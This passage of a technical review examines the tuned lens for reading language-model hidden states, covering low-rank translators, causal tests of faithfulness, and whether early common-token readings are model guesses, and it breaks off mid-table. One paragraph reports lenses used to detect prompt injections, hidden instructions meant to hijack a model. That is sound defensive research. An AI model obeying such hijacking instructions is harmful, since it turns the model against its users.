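Yom Din and colleagues fitted the maps on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. With the maps, top-1 agreement in the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2 was between 28% and 45%, and up to layer 44 it was more than 20 percentage points higher than without them. For BERT, reading the states directly gave almost no correct predictions in the first ten layers. With the maps, the top prediction matched the final one more than a quarter of the time from layer 3 onwards.

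They also checked by hand whether BERT's top five tokens at every layer fit grammatically into 50 sentences. With the maps, 85.4% of the tokens fit, compared with 52.8% without them. The maps worked on other kinds of text too. Swapping maps fitted on Wikipedia with maps fitted on news sentences lowered agreement by 5.5% and 8% in a 24-layer GPT-2, and hardly changed it in BERT.

Fitting the tuned lens by regression takes much less computation than training it with the KL loss, but regression minimises the squared error between states rather than the difference between predictions. The two methods can produce predictions with different levels of confidence.

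Suppose an early state leads to the final state (2, 0) in 75% of cases and (0, 2) in the other 25%, where the coordinates represent "cat" and "dog". With RMSNorm, the model's final probability of "cat" is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, which averages to 65%. Regression predicts the average state, (1.5, 0.5), which gives "cat" 71% after normalisation. This average is shorter than either final state, which reflects the uncertainty, but normalisation removes that information. A translator trained with the KL loss would learn to output a direction closer to (2, 1), which gives the correct 65%.

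The two measures of prediction quality in *Jump to Conclusions* would not reveal this kind of overconfidence, because they depend only on which token the lens ranks first. Another experiment does use confidence, stopping the computation at the first layer where the gap between the two highest probabilities is large enough. At 95% agreement with the full model, the 24-layer GPT-2 skipped about 3.3 layers with the maps and 1.4 without them. This shows that the maps' confidence helps decide when to stop, but not that the probabilities are correct, since a stricter threshold can make up for general overconfidence. Both 2023 papers left a direct comparison of the two methods to future work. Regression may be good enough for finding the top token, but entropy curves from it need more caution.

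### Translators with fewer parameters

A translator's size grows with the square of the model's width, which becomes a problem in large models. For LLaMA-3.3-70B, one full translator per layer adds up to 5.4 billion parameters. A low-rank translator restricts the matrix to the identity plus a correction that acts along only $r$ directions:

$$A_\ell = I + B_\ell C_\ell, \qquad B_\ell \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; C_\ell \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}.$$

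This needs $2dr$ parameters instead of $d^2$. At a width of 8,192 and a rank of 64, that is 1.6% as many.

Trimigno and colleagues call their version LoRA-Lens and report that it removes over 95% of the parameters while preserving fidelity to the model's output. In their later paper, which contains the geometric analysis, they put the sufficient rank at 3% to 10% of the width. By the formula above, this would remove 80% to 94% of the parameters, so the reduction seems to depend on the model or on how much loss of fidelity is acceptable.

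Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, varied the lens's rank on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. The table shows averages over all layers. Divergence is measured from the model's output, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The last column is the share of positions where the low-rank and full lenses have the same top token.

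| Rank | Weights compared with full lens | KL from the model's output | Same top token as full lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 | 57.0% |
| 32 | 8.3% | 0.696 | 65.5% |
| 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 | 70.3% |
| 128 | 33.3% | 0.574 | 74.6% |
| 384 | 100% | 0.539 | 79.3% |
| Full lens | 100% | 0.543 | 100% |

The gains become small after rank 64, which Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend as the default. Early layers are the hardest to approximate. At rank 64, the two lenses share a top token at 88.8% of positions in the final layer but at only 56.7% in layer 0.

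In the row for rank 384, the lens reproduces the model's output as well as the full lens does, but the two give different top tokens at about a fifth of positions. Many of these differences may be near-ties, where a tiny change in probability reorders two candidates. Still, a single early-layer top token read off a plot can depend on details of how the lens was trained, and is weaker evidence than an average over many positions.

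The two groups disagree about why low rank works. Trimigno and colleagues argue from the spectra of full translators in several model families that the maps are already low-rank. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the best rank-64 approximation of the full correction kept only 59% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries), and cutting a trained translator to rank 64 raised its final-layer divergence by 54%. But a translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens.

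They argue that a translator only has to be accurate for states the model produces, and only for differences that affect the output. Very different matrices can meet both conditions, so a low-rank matrix can work even when the full one isn't low-rank. This explanation fits their results well. But the two groups used different models and measures, so it may also be that the larger models in the other study really do have simpler corrections.

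Low-rank lenses also seem to keep enough detail for practical uses such as detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model. Belrose and colleagues had detected these using the layer-by-layer readings. On the five tasks where their original detector was nearly perfect, rank-64 lenses averaged 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, in models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters. On two harder tasks at 70 billion parameters, the rank-64 lenses scored 0.80 and 0.67, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens.

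### What training takes now

Belrose and colleagues reported in 2023 that a full set of translators took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. In Levmckinney's 2023 log, *pythia-160m-deduped*, a run for Pythia 160M took about 3 hours and 40 minutes on a single A10 GPU.

More recently, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained sets of low-rank lenses on A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory, which took a few GPU-hours for GPT-2, about 80 for LLaMA-3-8B and about 1,440 for LLaMA-3.3-70B. These sets also include lenses for the attention and MLP parts of each layer, with 194 lenses in total for the 8B model and 482 for the 70B model, so training one lens per layer should take less compute. They could not train full translators for the 70B model on their hardware. For a model with 405 billion parameters, they ran only eight training steps, to show that the process works at that size.

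Much of the memory used to train a tuned lens goes to comparing two distributions over the whole vocabulary at every position. On GPT-2 Small, comparing only the model's 512 most probable tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 GB to 4.8 GB and barely affected the final layer, but it raised the average divergence in layers 0 to 3 from 1.02 to 1.63 nats. A lens trained this way would again make early layers look less informative than they are. Replacing half of the 512 tokens with a weighted random sample from the rest of the vocabulary lowered the early divergence to 1.06 nats, with a peak memory of 8.2 GB.

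Ready-made translators mostly exist for older models. A file listing of AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens*, the collection that accompanies the original library, has folders for GPT-2, models from EleutherAI, Facebook and CarperAI, and some chat models. Yom Din and colleagues also published their maps for GPT-2 and BERT. Testing a downloaded translator on some text before relying on it is sensible, because one branch of *tuned-lens* records the removal of incorrectly trained LLaMA lenses.

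For a newer model, researchers will usually have to train their own lens. AlignmentResearch was still updating the library's code in August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects. AlignmentResearch's guide, *Training and evaluating lenses*, gives a single command that can split a large model across several GPUs. It can also move part of the work into ordinary memory, though this option is experimental and much slower. Pettyjohn and colleagues have also released their training code, with the settings for each run.

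## Does the tuned lens rely on what the model relies on?

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, but it can rely on different information to do so. A translator can learn to use any feature of a state that correlates with the final prediction, including features that the model's later layers never use. Probes are known to have this problem, so Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens for it.

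Suppose a text mentions Paris early on, and attention copies the word to the predicting position only at layer 20. At layer 10, the state at that position may already record that the text is about France. Even if no later layer uses this record to produce "Paris", a translator could learn that "Paris" often follows such states, and the lens would show the word ten layers before the model retrieves it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes this risk that the lens will infer from directions that predict what later layers will bring in.

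Barez and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational because information that a lens can decode need not play any causal role in the model's prediction. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the model's state and compare the effects on the lens and the model. Belrose and colleagues checked whether the directions that influence the lens's prediction also influence the model's, and whether changing them moves both predictions the same way.

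### Causal basis extraction

To find the directions that matter to the lens, Belrose and colleagues developed a method called causal basis extraction. It erases a direction from a state by setting the state's component along that direction to its average over a dataset. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and an average state $\bar h$, the erased state is

$$r(h, v) = h + \big(v \cdot (\bar h - h)\big)\, v.$$

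Setting the component to zero would be simpler, but it could remove a hidden bias term and make the direction seem more informative than it is.

The influence of a direction is the average KL divergence between the lens's output $f$ before and after the erasure:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big].$$

For example, suppose the output layer described earlier reads token A from the first coordinate and token B from the second, and the average state is (1, 1). Erasing the first coordinate of the state (3, 1) gives (1, 1), which lowers the probability of A from 88% to 50%, a divergence of 0.47 bits. Erasing the second coordinate changes nothing because it already has its average value. A coordinate's influence is the average of this divergence over many states.

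Causal basis extraction uses an optimiser to find the direction with the greatest influence on the lens's prediction, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Principal component analysis also finds perpendicular directions one after another, but it ranks them by variance. An outlier dimension can therefore have high variance but score low in causal basis extraction if the lens's output doesn't depend on it.

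Belrose and colleagues ran the search on 131,072 tokens from the Pile. They afterwards sorted the directions by influence, because the optimiser does not always find the best remaining direction. They then erased each direction from the model's own states at the same layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered outputs. This gave each direction two influence scores, one for the lens and one for the model.

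### The result in Pythia 410M

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens but a weak effect on the model. The record about France in the example above would have been such a direction, so finding none is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry.

The scores do not match for directions that barely affect the lens. Even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the trend line is nearly flat across these directions before it rises. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the model is somewhat more sensitive than the lens.

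Some of that extra sensitivity probably comes from attention. The lens reads each position separately, but the model's later layers also carry information between positions. Belrose and colleagues erased each direction at all positions at once, so erasures at many other positions could worsen the model's prediction at any one position. Later layers may also use some directions in ways the translator doesn't reproduce.

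### Stimulus-response alignment

A direction can matter to both the lens and the model but affect them differently. Erasing it might make the lens favour "dog" and the model favour "cat", and the two KL divergences could still be equal. To rule this out, Belrose and colleagues measured what they call stimulus-response alignment. The stimulus $S$ is the change in the lens's output after an intervention on the state, and the response $R$ is the change in the model's output after the same intervention. Their alignment is

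$$\text{sim}(S, R) = \frac{\sum_v w_v S_v R_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v S_v^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_v w_v R_v^2}}.$$

Here $S_v$ is the change in the lens's log-probability for token $v$, minus the weighted average change over all tokens, and $R_v$ is the same quantity for the model. The weight $w_v$ is the model's original probability for the token, so thousands of rare words don't dominate the result.

Suppose three tokens have equal weight and the stimulus is (2, −1, −1). A response of (4, −2, −2) gives an alignment of 1, because the measure ignores the size of the change. A response of (1, 0, −1) gives 0.87, and a response of (−2, 1, 1), the opposite of the stimulus, gives −1.

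For the intervention, Belrose and colleagues took the lens's ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the part of the state along them with the same part of a state from another, randomly chosen text. This keeps the altered state fairly realistic, since the new values also come from the model. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher at later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. But each lens was tested on its own ten directions, so the comparison does not show how the two lenses would react to the same change.

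### How a lens could pass these tests

The tests can miss a feature that only the lens uses, because the lens determines which directions the search finds. Suppose a state has two coordinates that are always equal. Both are 2 when the model will predict "cat" and −2 when it will predict "dog", and the two cases are equally common. The model's later layers double the first coordinate to get the lead of "cat" over "dog", while the lens adds the two coordinates. Both get a lead of 4 when the prediction is "cat".

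| Direction erased | Lens's lead for "cat" | Model's lead for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1), scaled to length 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1), scaled to length 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 4 |

Causal basis extraction first picks the direction (1, 1), which has the greatest influence on the lens, and then (1, −1), the only direction perpendicular to it. The lens and the model agree on both. But half of the lens's reading comes from a coordinate that the model doesn't use, and only erasing (0, 1) would reveal this. Swapping in values from another text would not reveal it, because both coordinates would change together.

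Training may even encourage this kind of reading. A squared penalty on the weights is 2 if the lens uses both coordinates with a weight of 1 each, but 4 if it uses only the first with a weight of 2. But in real texts, two features rarely match perfectly, and training favours the model's own feature wherever they differ. The problem is therefore likely to be smaller than in this example, though the 2023 tests don't show how small.

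The tests also average over texts. If erasing a direction changes the lens's output by 2 bits on 1% of texts and has no effect on the rest, the direction's influence is 0.02 bits. A lens could therefore match the model closely on average and still mislead on a particular prompt.

Finally, both models were small. In each layer, the full search optimises as many directions as the residual stream has entries, one after another, which Belrose and colleagues acknowledge is computationally intensive.

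### Later tests on other models

Li and Janson found the original search "expensive and unstable" and used an approximation based on the translator's matrix. They compared the tuned lens with a lens of their own that keeps the model's later MLPs but replaces each later attention layer's output at the last position with a learned constant. Their lens can continue the computation at that position but can't add information from earlier ones. At every layer, it scored better than the tuned lens on whether the same directions affected the lens and the model, and on whether their outputs changed in the same way.

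The tuned lens is therefore not as faithful to the model as a lens can be. Li and Janson's lens contains part of the model, so one would expect it to react more like the model. But its output includes computation the model has not yet done at the layer in question, which makes it less suitable for judging what an early state already contains.

Their paper also gives a reason to be careful with erasure in general. Replacing a component with its average removes information, but it can also disrupt later layers by giving them a value that does not fit the rest of the state. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to complete the right name, replacing the median attention head or MLP with the best possible constant did only 33% as much damage as replacing it with its average. If the same is true of single directions, Pythia 410M's scores partly reflect the replacement value, which could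 also contribute to the floor of 0.002 bits.

Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated causal basis extraction on GPT-2 and LLaMA-3-8B, with 16 directions per layer. Erasing one of the eight strongest directions changed the model's output by an average of 0.39 to 0.48 in GPT-2 and 0.69 to 0.81 in LLaMA-3-8B, compared with roughly 0.002 to 0.007 for random directions. The strongest directions had a much larger effect than random ones for every lens they tested, including the logit lens, so finding directions that matter to the model does not by itself distinguish the tuned lens.

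The lenses differed more in how well they ranked the directions. In GPT-2, the Spearman correlation was 0.71 for the full tuned lens, 0.57 to 0.61 for low-rank versions and 0.40 for the logit lens. In LLaMA-3-8B, all the lenses scored between 0.52 and 0.65, and the measure no longer separated them. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.89 from Pythia 410M, because sixteen strong directions are harder to rank than a set that also contains many weak ones.

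### Using a lens to choose where to intervene

If a lens tracks what the model uses, it should also help predict where a change to the model will work. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested this on questions that require an intermediate fact. They ran the model on one prompt that includes the fact and one that omits it, and took the difference between the model's states at each layer. Adding this difference to the second run can raise the probability of the right answer, and the size of the increase depends on the layer.

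The researchers used each lens to pick the layer where the answer's probability differed most between the two unaltered runs. The table shows how much of the best achievable gain each choice captured when they added the difference at two or four times its normal strength.

| Model and strength | Low-rank tuned lens | Full tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, 2× | 100% | 77% | 82% |
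| LLaMA-3-8B, 4× | 61% | 59% | 34% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, 2× | 100% | not trained | 95% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, 4× | 82% | not trained | 66% |

The logit lens always selected the last layer, which was the best choice at normal strength and better than the full tuned lens's layer 22 at double strength. The trained lenses had a clear advantage only at four times the normal strength. The low-rank column also shows the better of two training methods for the 8B model. The other method, which trained the lens only on the model's most probable tokens, led to the last layer too. When Pettyjohn and colleagues retrained the full tuned lens with different random seeds, the selected layer varied between 22, 24 and 31.

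Attempts to use lenses to reduce toxic output have had mixed results. Belrose and colleagues used lenses to find the MLP output vectors in OPT-125M most associated with toxic words, and switched off the top 20. Toxic completions fell from 50% to 39% when they used the tuned lens and to 43% when they used the logit lens, but four other small models showed no significant reduction. In LLaMA-3-70B, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that removing the attention heads flagged by their lens worked no better than removing random heads. The parts of a model where a lens detects toxic words are therefore not always the parts the model needs to produce them.

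### What a vocabulary readout leaves out

A lens can also fail to show information that the state contains. *What do your logits know?* compares tuned-lens readings with the full residual stream in three models that process images and text. The researchers asked each model to say in one word whether a certain object was in an image, then trained probes to recover other facts about the image. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The colour and size columns give the probes' accuracy for the object in the question, and the last column gives their average error in the number of other objects.

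| What the probe received | Colour | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Full state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Lens scores for all spellings of "yes" and "no", every layer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Lens scores for "Yes" and "No", every layer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final scores for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |

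Tracking a few tokens through all the layers preserves much of the state's information about the object in question, but less about the background. Linear probes that used only "Yes" and "No" scored at chance on two of the five background properties in all three models. Probes that used the full states scored above chance on both.

Much of this loss comes from looking at so few tokens. A vocabulary has many more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so someone with the scores of every token could work backwards to the normalised state almost exactly. If the translator's matrix is invertible, they could then recover the original state, except for what the normalisation discards, mainly the length of the translated vector. Directions that the unembedding gives almost no weight, such as the dozen or so in GPT-2 small, would be hard to recover in practice. But a typical lens plot shows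 only the top token at each layer, which is far less information than the probes in this study received.

The study also tried tuned-lens scores from one layer at a time. Scores from intermediate layers almost always predicted the image's properties much worse than the model's final scores did, even though the full state was most informative at an intermediate layer. This may be partly due to the translators, which the researchers trained only on text and then applied to states that contain information from images.

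The lens may be working properly even though this information is missing. The number of objects in the background may have no bearing on a yes-or-no answer, so training a lens to predict that answer would do little to make it display the number.

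## Are the common words a tuned lens shows in early layers the model's guesses?

In a model's first layers, the tuned lens mostly shows very common tokens such as "the". The model may start with a guess based on word frequency and then improve it. Alternatively, the lens's translator may supply the common words because they are its best prediction from a state that reveals little about the next token. Both explanations would produce similar plots, and no published experiment clearly separates them.

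### Common tokens first, rarer tokens later

The main evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which Gupta, Yeung and colleagues released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026. They applied ready-made tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. As inputs, they used English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, leaving anywhere from two words to several sentences. At each layer, they recorded the lens's top token and sorted it into one of four groups by how common it is in Wikipedia.

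| Group | Share of all tokens in Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| 10 most common tokens | 23–25% |
| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
| All others | 35–40% |

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the lens's top tokens at the first layer, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. In Llama3-8B, their share fell from about 57% to 30%. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up about 10% of the lens's top tokens in early layers and roughly four times that share of the final predictions.

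The tuned lens's top token in early layers usually differed from the model's final prediction. At the first layer, it differed about 80% of the time when it was one of the ten most common tokens, and almost always when it was outside the 100 most common.

The logit lens shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers instead. The common words appear only when a translator is added, so they could come from either the hidden state or the translator.

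Gupta and colleagues call the pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that early layers have little context from attention and cannot yet use the facts stored in the MLPs of the middle layers. Without context, the best guess for the next token is a very common one, and they think pretraining leads models to make such guesses.

The argument's last step is its weakest. The pretraining loss depends only on the final output, so a first-layer state that favours "the" lowers the loss only if later layers can use it. But the translator is trained to predict as well as possible from the first-layer state, so the argument for guessing common words applies more directly to the translator than to the model.

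Evidence from newer models supports the refinement half of the claim. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured in six models the depth at which a lens's prediction settles. In five of them, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. Across all six, the share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. But late settling doesn't show whether the earlier readings were the model's guesses.

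### What a translator learns from an uninformative state

Suppose the state at some layer contains no information about the text. The translator can then do no better than to output the same distribution $q$ at every position. Write $p_x$ for the model's final distribution after text $x$, and $\bar p$ for the average of $p_x$ over all texts. The training loss from the tuned lens splits into two parts:

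$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, \bar p)\big] + D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q).$$

The first part doesn't depend on $q$. The second is the marginal bias, which is zero when $q = \bar p$ and positive otherwise. The best constant output is therefore the model's average output. Since a language model's average output is close to the token frequencies, a translator whose input carries no useful information should output roughly those frequencies.

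If a lens gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position and every other token less, a plot of top tokens would show "the" 100% of the time. Showing only the top token exaggerates common words whenever the prediction is uncertain. This may also be why the ten most common tokens make up a third of Pythia's final predictions but only about a quarter of Wikipedia.

An uninformative state can even produce the whole guess-then-refine pattern. Suppose there are two equally common texts:

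| | "the" | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output after text 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Final output after text 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Average, and best constant reading | 40% | 30% | 30% |

In this example, the early lens shows "the" for both texts and the final output is "cat" or "dog", but the early state is empty and "the" is never the model's top prediction. The change therefore only looks like the model guessing a common word and then replacing it with one that suits the context.

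For a state that contains a little information, the best reading is likewise the model's final distribution averaged over all the texts that lead to that state. If the state records only that the current token is "of", the translator should output the model's average prediction after "of", which probably also has "the" near the top.

### Early states are not empty

The results for Pythia-6.9B rule out the extreme version of this explanation, in which the lens gives the same reading at every position. The same token would then always rank first, but about a quarter of the first-layer readings had a top token outside the ten most common tokens.

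The readings also match the final prediction too often to be unrelated to the text. Unrelated readings could match it no more often than the most common final prediction occurs. According to Gupta and colleagues, that token is "the", which makes up 4–5% of the corpus. Yet about 20% of the first-layer readings from the most common group match the final prediction. For constant readings to explain this, "the" would have to account for 20% of all final predictions, or about three fifths of the ten most common tokens' combined share. The early state more likely contains some information about the text, such as the identity of the current token.

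The rare early readings are harder to explain. Almost all of them differ from the final prediction, so a lens that always output "the" at these positions would probably do better. These readings may be the translator's errors rather than the model's guesses. To produce a constant output, a translator has to cancel everything in the state that varies, and weight decay or a short training run could leave some of that variation in place.

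### A related objection in print

No published paper seems to make the full argument about uninformative states. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) comes closest. Bigram predictions depend only on the current token, and the paper examines how well a linear map can produce them from a model's input embeddings, before any layer has run.

The measure of success was the correlation between two predictors' surprisals, the negative log-probabilities they give to the actual next token. Adding a linear map between the embeddings and the unembedding raised the correlation with true bigram surprisals from 0.628 to 0.936 for Pythia 1B, from 0.680 to 0.921 for a retrained GPT-2 small, and from 0.305 to 0.615 for Pythia 160M.

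A trained map can therefore extract plausible next-token predictions from a state before the model's layers have computed anything. Chang and Bergen conclude that the tuned lens may be too strong a probe, finding intermediate predictions the model does not make, while the logit lens is too weak and misses many that it does. They fitted their map to a small bigram-predicting part of each model instead of training a tuned lens on the full output, so their result shows that a linear map can do this but doesn't measure how much of any particular tuned lens reading arises this way. Word frequency alone would also produce part of the correlation, because almost any sensible predictor gives common tokens low surprisal.

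Their other results give the guess-then-refine view some support. In Pythia 1B, they found a subset of 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters that makes bigram-like predictions when all the others are set to zero, with a correlation of 0.959. The largest share of these parameters is in the first layer's MLP, and removing such subsets severely damaged the full models. They also found that the first layer sharply rotates the state away from the current token and towards the next-token prediction.

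However, finding such a subset is weak evidence by itself. In a version of Pythia 1B with trained embeddings but random weights everywhere else, the search found a subset with a correlation of 0.986, almost the same as the best subset in the trained model. The damage from removing these parameters is better evidence that the trained model uses them. Still, Chang and Bergen do not claim that models make bigram predictions in their early layers, and they note that "intermediate prediction" has no clear definition.

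### Word frequency in the output layer

Some of the common words in a lens's output come from a component that every lens shares. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that a bias parameter in the output stage of BERT and GPT-2 raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones. In GPT-2 small, this parameter is the offset of the final LayerNorm, which the lens adds regardless of what the state contains.

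This offset can have a large effect on early readings. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the bias it adds to each token's logit correlated at 0.656 with the log of the token's frequency. At the first layer of GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave the model's final prediction a median rank of 43, which worsened to 910 when the bias was subtracted. The post describes a beginner's small project, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a change this large suggests that much of the lens's apparent success at that layer came from favouring common tokens.

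Llama models have no such offset, but the translator's bias vector can have the same effect. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* also found that word frequency corresponds to a particular direction in output embedding space. If that holds in other models, a translator could make common tokens more likely by moving every state along that direction.

### The controls in the study

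Gupta and colleagues tested in two ways whether the tuned lens itself creates the common words. They first compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the average in the model's final output. At four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B, the averages matched, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers.

This rules out a lens that gives common tokens more probability overall than the model does, but the state could still be uninformative, because a translator that got no information from it would also match the averages. In the example with "the" at 5%, the averages match perfectly and "the" is still the top token at every position.

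For the second control, the researchers trained new translators with "the" weighted a thousand times less in the loss. They were concerned that common tokens dominate KL divergence, so a translator might learn to recover only those. After the change, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. They take this as evidence that the early states really contain the word.

The result shows that "the" can appear this often without its full weight in training. Any further conclusion depends on how the weight was reduced, and the paper's description fits more than one procedure.

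The training loss may have multiplied the term for "the" in the KL sum by 1/1000 at every position. For an uninformative state, the best constant output would then give "the" a probability of about 0.005% instead of 5%. But "the" should almost disappear from the lens's readings of informative states too. Where the model's final probability for "the" is 90%, the best reading would be about 0.9%, because the terms for other tokens keep their full weight and would push it down. If the loss was weighted this way, "the" still appears because the translators did not reach the optimum. The state may contain "the" so strongly that training did not remove it, or the translator may have raised "the" along with other common tokens.

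They may instead have ignored most of the positions where the next word is "the". The soft labels at other positions would still give "the" some probability. Suppose the model gives "the" 50% at 10 positions out of 100 and zero elsewhere, and the next word really is "the" at 5 of those 10. Leaving out those 5 lowers the average probability of "the" from 5% to 2.6%. This is still about as high as the average for the ten most common tokens, so a translator with an uninformative state could still show "the".

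The paper also argues that if the loss caused the common words, they would dominate at every layer, because all the translators have the same kind of loss, but they dominate only in early layers. This is a good argument against a fixed bias that ignores the state. However, common words would also fade with depth if early states were uninformative, because later states contain more information and the best reading moves away from the average.

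### Controls that would help decide

A better test would measure what the lens shows when it has no information about the text. The simplest way is to train a translator with only a bias vector, which gives the same reading, $W_U N(b_\ell)$, at every position. (The debiased logit lens of Belrose and colleagues also uses the hidden state.) Researchers could also skip the training and use the average output $\bar p$, whose error is the first term in the equation above.

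If the tuned lens's error at the first layer is close to this baseline, the lens extracts almost no information from the state. For example, if the baseline error is 6 bits, a tuned lens with an error of 5.9 bits would get nearly all of its output from the translator, while one with an error of 4 bits would use substantial information from the state.

A second control is to train a translator on shuffled pairs, matching each state with the model's final output at another, randomly chosen position. The states keep their usual statistics but contain no information about the outputs they are paired with. If this translator produced the same mix of common and rare top tokens on Wikipedia as the real one, the mix would not be evidence that the model is guessing. This control is fairer than a constant because it includes the effects of weight decay and incomplete training. Gupta and colleagues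 report neither control.

A third translator, trained on the bare embeddings, would show how much depends on the current token alone. *Darkness Visible* includes one for its 12-layer model. That translator is 3.5% accurate, no better than expected from always predicting a very common token. Accuracy rises to 9.0% after the first layer, which could come from attention to earlier words or from the MLP processing the current token.

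Plots could also show how far each token's probability departs from its average. Suppose the lens gives "the" a probability of 6%, against an average of 5%, and "York" a probability of 3%, against an average of 0.01%. The state has raised the probability of "York" by a factor of 300 and that of "the" by a factor of only 1.2, but a plot of top tokens would show "the".

Even these controls would not show whether the model itself uses a frequency-based guess. A guess that is the same at every position would be part of the average state, which the tuned lens erasure tests leave in place. To detect it, researchers would have to change that average and measure the effect on the model's output.

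### Function words and facts

Gupta and colleagues also argue that models use fewer layers for easier predictions. For each token the model finally predicted, they found the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked it first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this was around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", but closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Word frequency could explain much of this difference. If an early lens shows "the" for most texts, it will match the final prediction whenever that prediction is "the", even if the model has not yet computed anything relevant. The measure also counts the first time a token reaches the top, even if it later drops. The researchers acknowledge that frequency could account for the result, and they used factual questions to separate frequency from difficulty.

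In these questions, the model completes sentences such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". The results cover only the cases it answered correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers first reached the top rank at around layer 15, and the first token of longer answers at around layer 25. For three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens appeared at around layers 27, 20 and 12.

A general preference for common words is unlikely to explain why the first token of a longer answer appears so late. It is less surprising that later tokens appear early. "City" is a likely continuation of "New York" even without the question, so the model may be able to predict it in early layers from little more than the preceding words. When models answered incorrectly, longer answers no longer took more layers on average than one-token answers, so producing a longer answer does not always require extra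 depth.

### Answer options in multiple-choice tasks

The study's results on tasks with a fixed set of answers are harder to attribute to word frequency. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four solved examples followed by a new question, then tracked the average rank of each possible answer through the layers. The tasks included MMLU, a set of exam questions answered A, B, C or D, and a sentiment task answered "positive" or "negative".

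The valid answers rose to the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of the network, and their order changed in the later layers. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B tended to rank A higher in the middle layers and C and D higher in later ones. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead until the last layer. The researchers conclude that models first collect the valid options and then reason about which to choose.

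The letters A to D are not the most likely next tokens in ordinary text, so a translator that ignored the state would not put them first. The state must therefore contain something about the kind of answer required. The evidence that the model reasons between the options is weaker because the ranks are averages over many questions. A change in the average from A to C does not mean that the model switched between them on any particular question. The lens may rank "positive" first for so long because the state contains the type of task but not yet the answer.

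The translator could also infer the options from a sign that the text is a multiple-choice question, even if the model has not promoted those tokens. A patching experiment can check this without using the lens to read the outcome. The researchers replaced states in runs on MMLU prompts with states from runs on sentiment prompts. If the model collects the options at a certain depth, it should still be able to answer with a letter when the state is replaced before that depth, but a state inserted later should carry over the sentiment options.

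The researchers used the tuned lens to predict where this change would occur. They defined the transition as the first layer at which all the top-ranked tokens are valid options (the top four for MMLU and the top two for sentiment). In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the predicted layer matched the change in the patching results. This match is stronger evidence than the rank curves because it concerns the model's own output. It supports the claim that the state's contribution to the answer changes at that layer, but not necessarily that the model reasons after it.

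In Llama3-8B, the predicted transition did not match, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to their strict definition. Around the transition, "neutral" was among the model's top choices on the sentiment task, though it was not a permitted answer. On MMLU, only three of the four letters reached the top four at first, and sometimes an option appeared in lower case. The model may therefore have identified the type of answer well before the lens's top choices met the definition. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the mismatch. A looser definition that accepts these near misses would have to predict the transition in Llama3-8B and still work for the other three models.

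## Can the tuned lens hide intermediate steps?

To answer some questions, a model has to compute an intermediate result that never appears in its output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve the number of legs spiders have. A lens that shows this process should display "spider" in the middle layers. The tuned lens is more likely to display a number, because it is trained to match the model's final output at every layer.

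### Why training favours the answer

Suppose a middle state contains "spider" in a form that the output layer can read, along with a sign that a number comes next. The table compares two possible readings of this state for a three-token vocabulary.

| | "8" | "6" | "spider" | KL from final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
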